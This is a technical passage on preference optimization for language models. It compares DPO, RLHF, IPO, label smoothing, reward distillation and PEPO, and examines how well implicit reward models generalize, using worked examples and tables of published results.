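The explanation is sound, but the relevant difference is that RLHF fixes the reward before it trains the policy. Developers can then choose β, and training the policy for longer brings it closer to a fixed target. In DPO, the same weights determine the reward and the policy, so each further step also raises the target. The explanation doesn't depend on the implicit reward being infinite, since the implicit reward, like an explicit one, is finite at every step of training. A DPO run that stops when βh equals 3 gives w the same odds against l as RLHF with that reward model.

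### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss can eliminate a response that everyone dislikes, and Fisch and colleagues show that it doesn't stop preferred responses from losing probability either. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 states that at every global minimum of the loss, for any β, the odds of the preferred response w against the rejected response l are infinitely larger than under the reference.

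Corollary 1 then describes all the minima. Provided the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy minimizes the loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response more than zero. The probability of a preferred response can be very small. If o is a response that nobody compared, a policy that produces o 99.9% of the time and the preferred response w 0.1% of the time has the same loss as one that almost always produces w.

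The corollary identifies the policies that minimize the loss, but not which one training approaches. In the setting it assumes, gradient descent from the reference avoids the bad ones. Each step raises the parameter for w, lowers the parameter for l by the same amount and leaves the parameter for o unchanged, so probability gathers on the preferred responses. w can lose out to another response only if raising w also raises that response, which can happen once responses share parameters.

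Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which has one parameter per word and ignores word order. Each training step changes a word's parameter in proportion to how many more times the word occurs in w than in l. For example, with a vocabulary of five words, the preferred answer could be "the sky is blue" and the rejected one "the sky is green". Training then raises the parameter for "blue", lowers the one for "green" and leaves the other three unchanged. The table shows the result when all parameters start at 0 and those for "blue" and "green" have reached 3 and −3.

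| Four-word text | Probability at the start | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| the sky is blue | 0.0016 | 0.00007 |
| the sky is green | 0.0016 | 0.0000002 |
| blue blue blue blue | 0.0016 | 0.57 |

The preferred answer is now about 400 times as probable as the rejected one, as the loss requires, but its own probability has fallen by a factor of 23. Most of the probability has gone to a text that repeats the distinguishing word. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar output with their unweighted loss, where the model kept repeating "when".

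They prove in Proposition 2 that each training step lowers an upper bound on the probability of w or leaves it unchanged. The probability itself can rise first, and in this example it climbs to about 0.0022 before it falls. The damage is greatest when the two answers are nearly the same. If they shared no words and repeated none, training would raise all the words of w equally, and no repeated word would overtake w.

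A real language model predicts each word from its context, so it can learn to write "blue" after "the sky is" without writing it everywhere. The bag-of-words model therefore exaggerates the effect. But Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO made preferred responses less probable in ordinary language models, so some of the effect occurs in practice too.

### A test on skewed data

Fisch and colleagues then tested whether an explicit reward helps when the data is misleading, using the standard task of summarizing Reddit posts. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabeled every pair with it, so that they could score the final summaries by the same standard that produced the labels. The oracle labeled the longer summary as better in 61% of pairs.

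From the relabeled data they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won varied across the sets from 20% to 80%, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the sets with low percentages, length appears to count against a summary, contrary to the oracle's preferences. On each set they trained DPO, IPO and several versions of reward distillation, which fits an explicit reward model first and then trains the policy to match it. For every method, including DPO, they tried many values of β and used a validation set to select among the trained policies.

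- **Shorter summaries win at least half the time.** All the distillation methods obtained significantly more oracle reward than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). A version that distills from five reward models generally did best.
- **Longer summaries win more than 60% of the time.** Distillation from a single reward model did best and again beat both DPO and IPO significantly.

The differences were small on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, a dataset without an artificial bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the version with five reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. In direct comparison with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

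Judging from the reported batch sizes, the reward models went through the data about six times and the policies about five, so a shorter training run doesn't explain the reward models' advantage. A finite target can't be the whole explanation either, because IPO has one and still did worse. A version of DPO with an added penalty that keeps the margin finite also showed no benefit over the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude from this that the distillation loss itself matters. A likely reason is that a reward model gives each pair its own margin, based on what it has learned from all the others, whereas IPO aims for the same margin on every pair.

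For the version with five reward models, Fisch and colleagues trained the models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the policy's data favored short summaries, the policy tended to match the reward models that favored long ones. This works well for a known bias that developers can vary on purpose. Nath and colleagues object that such an ensemble must be constructed carefully, which limits its use. Their own method distills from a single explicit reward model instead.

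### Stopping early

The simplest way to keep the margin finite is to stop training early, which developers already do and which needs no reward model. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They assume one-token answers and prompts that fall into two clusters with opposite preferences. If the clusters are well separated and there is enough data, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly, even when a substantial share of the training labels is wrong. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in one popular dataset are noise. Their guarantee concerns the sign of the margin on new pairs and implies little about what the policy writes.

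Choosing when to stop is harder. Fisch and colleagues point out that training damages nearly identical pairs sooner than dissimilar ones, so stopping early enough to protect the first group leaves the second underfitted. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that the usual criterion, the lowest validation loss, is unreliable. When they trained several models with DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one.

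### Softer labels

Label smoothing changes the loss so that it has a minimum. It treats each recorded choice as wrong with a small probability ε, and replaces the DPO loss with

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the weight on the resulting update as (1 − ε)σ(−βh) − εσ(βh), where h is the margin. The weight is zero when σ(βh) = 1 − ε, or h = log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β. With 10% smoothing (ε = 0.1), this target margin is 2.197/β. Above it, the weight is negative and training reduces the margin.

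A finite target can still be large. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2.197/β is about 22, so the odds of w against l must grow about 3.5 billion-fold. In a 200-token response, that means making each token about 12% more probable if l's probability stays the same. The target is also the same for every pair, however slight the preference. Label smoothing needs no separate reward model, but it works equally well for training one. Chowdhury and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used exactly this loss to train explicit reward models on noisy data.

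Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different loss, robust DPO, which corrects on average for randomly flipped labels. It doesn't bound the margin, because the weight on its update is always positive and approaches ε/(1 − 2ε) as h grows, or 0.125 for ε = 0.1. On a pair with only one label, robust DPO therefore keeps pushing the margin up with nearly constant weight long after ordinary DPO has almost stopped. Their guarantees are for simpler, log-linear policies.

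Cho and colleagues set the target preference probability from the votes. If w received v votes and l received u, the target is (v + 1)/(v + u + 2). This gives 91% for 101 votes against 9, and 52% for 15 against 14. A response that wins three votes out of three gets a target of 80% instead of 100%, so the implicit reward difference stops at log 4, or about 1.39. In general, n unanimous votes give a difference of log(n + 1), which grows with n but stays finite.

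They compared these methods on the Reddit data, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the model before preference training, on prompts from the same dataset.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52% | 28% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 49% | 29% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 51% | 38% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 49% | 24% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 49% | 25% |
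| DPO with vote-based targets | 52% | 41% |
| IPO | 50% | 43% |

On Pythia, the methods hardly differed. On LLaMA, methods with lower margin targets did better, and robust DPO did worst, as its gradient would suggest. But every figure for LLaMA is below 50%, so by this measure all seven methods made the model worse, and the remedies only reduced the harm. For datasets without votes, Cho and colleagues derived the targets from GPT-4's scores for each response. That avoids training a reward model but brings back a scalar rating from outside.

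### Distillation and pessimism

Distillation openly brings the reward model back. Developers fit an explicit reward r to the comparisons and then train the policy to minimize the average of

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh]²

where h is now the margin of y₁ over y₂. The minimum is at h = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β, which is finite whenever the reward is, so β once again controls how far the policy moves. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is also the best RLHF policy for r, provided the training pairs cover all possible responses. The method needs no reinforcement learning, and developers can compute the rewards for all the training pairs once, in advance. It is reward-free only in the sense that it has no reinforcement learning loop.

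The penalty that Fisch and colleagues added to DPO in their tests needs no reward model. It is γ times the average of log(πref/π) over responses drawn from the reference. This average is the reverse of the usual KL divergence, and it goes to infinity if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference can produce, so the probability of l can't fall to zero. In a simplified case with the probability of w held fixed, the optimum is βh = log(β/γ − 1). Label smoothing with ε = γ/β would set the same target, so γ = β/10 again gives 2.197.

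Fisch and colleagues call this penalty pessimistic because it guards against errors in the fitted reward. Barla and colleagues apply the same idea to several policies in a method called PEPO. They split the dataset into separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each, using small sets of added weights to limit the resources needed. To answer a prompt, PEPO gives each possible response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A response is therefore likely only if every policy assigns it a high probability.

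On AlpacaEval 2, PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady over further training, as long as the ensemble had at least two or three members, depending on the model. At its best checkpoint, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral 7B. The better of two earlier pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8% at its best checkpoint. PEPO takes longer to generate text than a single model, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that developers could train further.

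PEPO does not by itself stop the margin from diverging. Suppose the ensemble has two members and only one was trained on the pair. That member gives l almost no probability, while the other gives w and l one half each. PEPO takes the lower probability for each response, which is one half for w and almost zero for l, so after rescaling the ensemble still gives l almost no probability. The theory prevents this by considering only policies whose implicit reward differences stay below a fixed limit. In practice, Barla and colleagues add a constant to βh inside the loss, which slows the growth of βh but leaves the loss without a minimum. The ensemble does help with the problem in Corollary 1, because if one member shifts probability to a text that nobody compared and the others do not, taking the lowest probability keeps that text improbable.

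Barla and colleagues describe PEPO as DPO-like because it learns no explicit reward model. But each member of PEPO's ensemble fits an implicit scalar reward to the data, and the derivation defines a worst-case reward as the lowest of these for each response. The combined policy is the exact RLHF solution for that worst-case reward. PEPO's guarantee also assumes that a bounded true reward generated the preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, and it covers only finite sets of prompts and responses with a separate probability for each. The amount of data it requires grows exponentially with that bound, so the guarantee is weakest where preferences are closest to unanimous.

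## Whether the implicit reward works as a reward model

Every policy, including the one DPO trains, is optimal for its own implicit reward, β log(π/πref). Putting the implicit reward of any π into the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies πref by π/πref, which gives back π. The sum Z is 1, and the result doesn't depend on how π was trained. It requires only that both models can produce the same texts. A model fine-tuned to insult its users is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, just as a helpful one is. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on a family of image-generating models, accordingly defines the implicit reward for any policy and only then fits it to comparisons.

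### One policy, several rewards

The implicit reward depends on β and the reference policy as well as the trained policy. In the sky example, the trained policy produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. The table shows the implicit rewards for this same policy under different choices of β and the reference policy.

| πref(A) | β | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
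| 0.5 | 1 | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.36 | −5.11 | 8.47 | 99.98% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.10 | −1.35 | 21% |

Changing β alters how strong a preference the reward implies but not which response it ranks higher, whereas changing the reference can reverse the ranking. The policy's weights contain neither β nor the reference, so anyone who downloads a DPO model needs to know which model it started from to compute its reward. When the reference is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models under realistic disturbances, sets πref to 1 for every response, which leaves only the policy's log-probability. In the last row of the table, that substitution would put A ahead by 0.85, although the actual implicit reward puts B ahead by 1.35.

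The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that a policy has learned what people want. In the fourth sense of "reward-free", a scalar counts only if training fits it to the data and the policy maximizes it. Every policy meets the second condition, so only the first can rule a scalar out. DPO meets the first condition, but whether its implicit reward deserves the name "reward model" depends on how well it predicts choices outside the training data.

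### What a fit recovers when the model is false

DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry reward as RLHF even when no scalar reward explains people's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify this reward in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They define the preference for one response over another as the share of recorded comparisons between the two that the first wins. In Theorem 5.2, they split the Bradley–Terry loss into a constant and the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities over the compared pairs. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

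That weighting can change the fitted rewards even when people's preferences stay the same. Take the earlier example in which people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time. When the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the fitted rewards are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. If A is hardly ever compared with C, the rewards approach 0.85, 0 and −0.85, which predicts an 84% preference for A over C. If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, the rewards approach 0.42, 0 and −0.42, and the predicted preference for A over B is only 60%. If preferences truly followed a Bradley–Terry model, the mix of pairs would not change the best fit, provided the comparisons connect all the responses.

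Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 16 items. They distorted a set of Bradley–Terry preferences without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model, then fitted rewards to samples from both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards were about equally close to the target in both cases. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the distorted ones. More data would shrink the first error toward zero, but part of the second would remain.

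### Is the fitted number a measure of value?

In one case the fitted reward has a simple formula. Suppose the winners come from a distribution p₊ and the losers from a distribution p₋, drawn independently for each prompt. The data then contains y beating y′ with frequency p₊(y)p₋(y′), and y′ beating y with frequency p₊(y′)p₋(y). The ratio of these two frequencies is the odds that y wins, and its logarithm is a difference of two scores:

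r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)]

The Bradley–Terry model therefore holds exactly, whatever the two distributions are. Pukdee and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.4 and note that the formula resembles DPO's implicit reward. They add that developers can enforce the independence by having one "good" and one "bad" generator write the responses.

Whether such a score measures value depends on how the generators differ. Suppose a strong model writes every winner and a weak model every loser, and nobody reads the answers. The strong model is correct 80% of the time and uses headings in 90% of its answers. The weak model is correct 60% of the time and uses headings in 10%. For each model, correctness and the use of headings are independent. Being correct then adds log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 to an answer's score, and being wrong adds log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. Having headings adds 2.20, and lacking them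 subtracts 2.20. A wrong answer with headings scores 1.50, while a correct one without them scores −1.91. The fitted model predicts that the wrong answer beats the correct one 97% of the time, which matches how often it wins in this dataset.

This reward predicts the labels as well as any model could, and it measures how likely the strong model is to have written the text. It measures value only to the extent that value is what separates winners from losers. If the weak model is also the reference and β is 1, the best policy is the strong model itself, including its use of headings.

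In most preference data, a person chooses between two answers from the same model. The winner and loser then aren't independent, because a mediocre answer tends to win only against a worse one. The formula above fails in this case, although the Bradley–Terry model may still hold. Pukdee and colleagues warn especially about pairs in which someone produced the winner by editing the loser. The dependence in these pairs is strong, and they suggest that the Bradley–Terry model may describe the data poorly. Dependence doesn't prove that the model fits poorly, though, because the winner and loser are also dependent in ordinary comparisons that follow it perfectly.

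A reward model that fits its training data well may still misjudge other responses. Pukdee and colleagues trained explicit reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback itself, 78% after training on SHP, a collection of Reddit comments, and 74% and 75% after training on two datasets with many safety questions. They link the two lowest scores to poor "connectivity", meaning that two candidate rewards can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree about the test responses. SHP had the best connectivity of the four, but the rewards learned from it separated responses by smaller margins than those from UltraFeedback.

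### How implicit rewards do on unseen pairs

Accuracy in these tests is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%. Only the order of the two rewards counts, so β doesn't affect the scoring. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would compare with an explicit reward outside the training distribution. Their Theorem 1 can't settle this, because it concerns which rewards a policy can express, not which one training finds from limited data.

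Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each on one of three preference datasets, and tested them on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across the study's five settings, which also included controlled changes of prompt or response, the implicit reward model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

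Explicit and implicit reward models differ even when they are trained from the same starting weights, on the same data and with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each one computes the reward. An explicit reward model turns the whole response into one vector, the network's hidden representation, and multiplies it by a learned vector of weights. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens.

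They then calculate how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. In the explicit model, the other response's reward rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's, even if it shares no words with the winner. In the implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the tokens match. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the words that could have replaced it, which often mean the same thing.

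In a small example, a model can answer a question with one of four words, and people prefer "yes" to "no". Training raises the logit of "yes" (its score before softmax converts scores into probabilities) by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1.

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| sure | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.48 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.48 |
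| nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.48 |

"Sure" and "nope" now have the same negative reward. Theorem 2 of the paper proves more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of responses that never occurred in training, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank "sure" above "nope" if its representations of "sure" and "yes" are close enough.

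Implicit reward models can do worse than chance on longer responses. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer hand-written replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. Both kinds of reward model reached 100% accuracy on the original replies. On reworded replies, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

The main experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, a set of math problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The tests covered held-out data from the same source, data that differed mainly in wording (including French and Spanish translations for the chat models), and data from other domains.

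| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The rows on wording match the theory. The third row is surprising, because the implicit reward learned from chat scores 10 points higher on mathematics and code than the explicit one, and higher than it does on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for future work, but the result means that "implicit rewards generalize worse" is too broad. This is compatible with the findings of Lin and colleagues, who mostly tested on other chat and summarization data. The two studies disagree about held-out chat data from the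 training source, where one found a tie and the other a gap of more than 10 points. Differences in training settings may be responsible, but nobody has shown which.

### Explanations that don't hold up

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ at 0.847 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 4,800. If the reference model finds a correct solution once in 10³⁰ attempts, the trained policy will in practice still never find one, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one. This counts against a popular explanation for the gap, which *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also gives, that DPO has to learn to write good answers and that this is harder than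 learning to recognize them.

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to confirm that an implicit reward model can judge answers it cannot generate. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. On new networks, the implicit reward model told valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly ahead of the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid route when asked to write one. The difficulty of generating answers therefore does not explain why implicit reward models judge poorly. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, it might still explain why a DPO policy writes worse answers than an RLHF policy.

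They also tested two other differences between the models. An explicit reward model normally uses only the representation of the complete response, so they trained one on the representations of every token in the response. Since only the implicit reward subtracts a reference, they also trained implicit models without one. Neither difference explained the gap.

*Empirical Studies* also attributes the implicit reward's weakness to DPO's reliance on token probabilities. It proposes computing the reward without the softmax and reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective. In the four-word example, this would leave "sure" at zero instead of pushing it down, but "nope" would also be at zero, so the model still couldn't distinguish them. Without the softmax, the score is also no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions, and the argument that the policy is optimal for it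 no longer applies.

### A benchmark of changing preferences

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether a reward model notices what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a request that makes it the most suitable one. One request about armed robbery, for example, asks for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation that will hold the attention of teenagers. Every request comes in three phrasings. The benchmark has three measures:

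- **Pairwise accuracy** is how often the suitable answer scores higher than another one. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Best-of-N accuracy** is how often it scores higher than all three others. Guessing gives 25%.
- **Ranking consistency** is how often all three phrasings produce the same order of the four answers.

| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
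| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (EndoRM) | plain log-probabilities | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |

The gap between 70.0% and 55.4% exaggerates the effect of the reward's form, since the top model has a different base model and different training data. The two Tülu models share a base model, and the one with an explicit reward scores 7 points higher. Both DPO models date from 2023 or 2024, and language models wrote all the requests and answers in the benchmark.

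EndoRM scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities that an ordinary chat model gives to its tokens, without using a reference model or DPO's implicit reward. Each token's weight is 0.93 times the previous token's, so about half the total weight falls on the first ten tokens. This score beats both DPO models by about 6 points or more. The base models differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it is hard to credit DPO's fitting with much when a score that needs no additional training does better.

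The DPO models look best on consistency, where they scored 58.8% and 55.9%, close to the top explicit model's 58.0%. But a judge that ranked the four answers in the same order for every request would be 100% consistent. Since each answer suits exactly one of the four requests, that judge would also score 50% on pairwise accuracy and 25% on best-of-N. The DPO models' other scores are not far above those figures, so much of their consistency may come from ranking the answers similarly whatever the request.

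### Labeling new answers

Developers can also use the implicit reward to create more training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DICE, which starts from a DPO model and has it write 16 answers to each prompt. DICE uses the implicit reward to choose the best and worst answers as a new preference pair, then runs another round of DPO with the current policy as the new reference.

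After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 model. Continuing DPO on the original data instead raised Zephyr's win rate to 13.4%, but it then fell to 5.0%. There was no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

Much of the gain depends on correcting the reward. Under the uncorrected implicit reward, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. DICE subtracts a penalty for each character, set so that winners and losers have about the same average length, and mixes in some of the original preference data. One round with neither change raised Zephyr only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With the length penalty alone, it reached 18.9%, and with both changes, 19.0%.

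In an idealized version of this procedure, the new labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the first round's implicit reward, so they add no information about what people want. In the sky example, the first round multiplied the odds of A by 7/3. A second round starting from the new policy would multiply them by 7/3 again, and the policy would then produce A 84% of the time. Halving β in the first round would have had the same effect. Real training also shows the model new answers that it generated itself, which Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect is one of the main sources of the improvement.

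One test contradicts the usual finding that explicit reward models judge answers better than implicit rewards do. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time. An explicit model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed 65.6% of the time. With so few pairs, the implicit reward's lead over the model trained on 555,000 comparisons could be due to chance. GPT-4o may also share the implicit reward's bias toward long answers, which would inflate their agreement.

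Lin and colleagues ran a similar procedure with Gemma 2B and got the opposite result. They started from a DPO model with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two rounds with labels from an explicit reward model raised the win rate to 13.9%, while two rounds with labels from the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%. They used a new set of prompts, whereas DICE reuses prompts from its preference data. An implicit reward may work fairly well for judging a model's own answers to familiar prompts and less well elsewhere, which would be consistent with both results.

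Other work applies the implicit reward to parts of an answer. The reward is a sum of one log-ratio per token, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) treats this sum as a substitute for a trained reward model, with no new annotation needed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) discusses a version that scores each reasoning step but trains only on whether the final answer is correct. It points out a mismatch between training, which adjusts the total for the whole answer, and scoring, which uses partial totals. If a correct solution has a total of 1, the training loss is the same whether its two halves contribute 2 and −1 or 0.5 each.

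### Choosing which pairs to train on

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use the implicit reward to shrink a dataset. They use an existing DPO model and its reference to compute the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, and keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest differences. They then train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on these pairs with DPO. The table gives the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 2.6% before this training.

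| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected tenth did about as well as the full dataset or better. A random tenth came close, so the selection added only about one percentage point. For training explicit reward models, the selected pairs beat random ones by 1 to 4 points on RewardBench, a standard test, but the full set was better on three of the four datasets.

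Qi and colleagues justify the method by the DPO gradient, which gives more weight to pairs with a small reward difference. But that weighting applies to the model used to compute the difference, and they train a different model, which gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

The ranking also puts negative differences first, where the implicit reward scores the rejected response above the preferred one. If a quarter of the pairs had negative differences, the selected tenth would consist entirely of such pairs. The selection would then work either because the implicit reward is wrong about those pairs, or even though it is right and the labels are wrong.

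## Identity preference optimization and the win rate it maximizes

DPO's implicit reward can grow without limit when one response always wins. Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) so that the KL penalty still constrains the policy in that case. IPO does not use the Bradley–Terry model, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls it "preference model free". It still trains the policy to maximize a number for each response, which is how often people prefer that response to one drawn at random.

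### One objective, two choices of Ψ

Azar and colleagues start from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′ as an answer to a given prompt. Let μ be the comparison distribution, from which the compared responses come, and let Ψ (psi) be any function that never decreases. The general objective is

maximize over π: (average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ) − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

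The policy controls only y, so we can average over y′ first. This gives each response a score:

g(y) = average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over y′ drawn from μ

The objective is now the RLHF objective with g as the reward, so its solution π(y) is proportional to πref(y) · exp(g(y)/β).

- **Log-odds.** If Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for.
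- **Identity.** If Ψ(q) = q, then g(y) is the win rate of y against μ. This choice gives IPO its name.

The two functions weight improvements very differently. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Under the identity function, the same two improvements add 0.1 and 0.009.

Averaging log-odds gives exactly the same scores as DPO only under the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, averaging the log-odds over a uniform μ gives scores of about 0.56, 0 and −0.56. DPO fits the closest Bradley–Terry model, which gives 0.58, 0 and −0.58.

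### The IPO loss

For the identity, the solution implies that the best policy's log-ratio margin between any two responses is

h(y, y′) = [win rate of y − win rate of y′]/β

A developer could train the policy by regression, minimizing the average squared difference between the two sides. But preference datasets contain individual choices, not win rates. Azar and colleagues show that one choice can stand in for the difference between two win rates. Let I be 1 if the rater picked y and 0 if the rater picked y′. Then the average of

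[h(y, y′) − I/β]²

has the same minimum as the regression on win rates.

This is surprising, because for any particular pair the average of I is P(y ≻ y′), which is generally not the difference between the win rates. The substitution works because h is itself a difference, u(y) − u(y′), where u is log(π/πref), and because y and y′ are independent draws from μ. When we expand the two squares, the policy and the preferences appear together only in the average of h times I in one loss and the average of h times the difference in win rates in the other. Both averages equal the average of u(y) · (2 × win rate of y − 1), so the two losses differ only by a constant.

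Each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once as w against l with I = 1 and once as l against w with I = 0. Averaging (h − 1/β)² and h², where h is now the margin of w over l, gives the IPO loss, up to a constant:

[h − 1/(2β)]²

Training moves the margin toward 1/(2β), whether it starts above or below that value. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so the odds of w against l should grow about 148-fold. If raters disagree about a pair, the opposing labels partly cancel, and the margin settles at (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share who prefer w. Cho and colleagues use this target in a version of IPO based on vote counts.

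### When one response always wins

Suppose w and l are the only responses, μ and the reference policy each produce them equally often, and everyone prefers w. Half the time, w is compared with another w drawn from μ, which counts as half a win, so the win rate is 3/4 for w and 1/4 for l. The best policy then produces w with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1.

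The table compares the two methods' best policies, again starting from equal odds.

| Share who prefer w | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 10 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.9998 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.60 | > 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.62 | > 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.99 |

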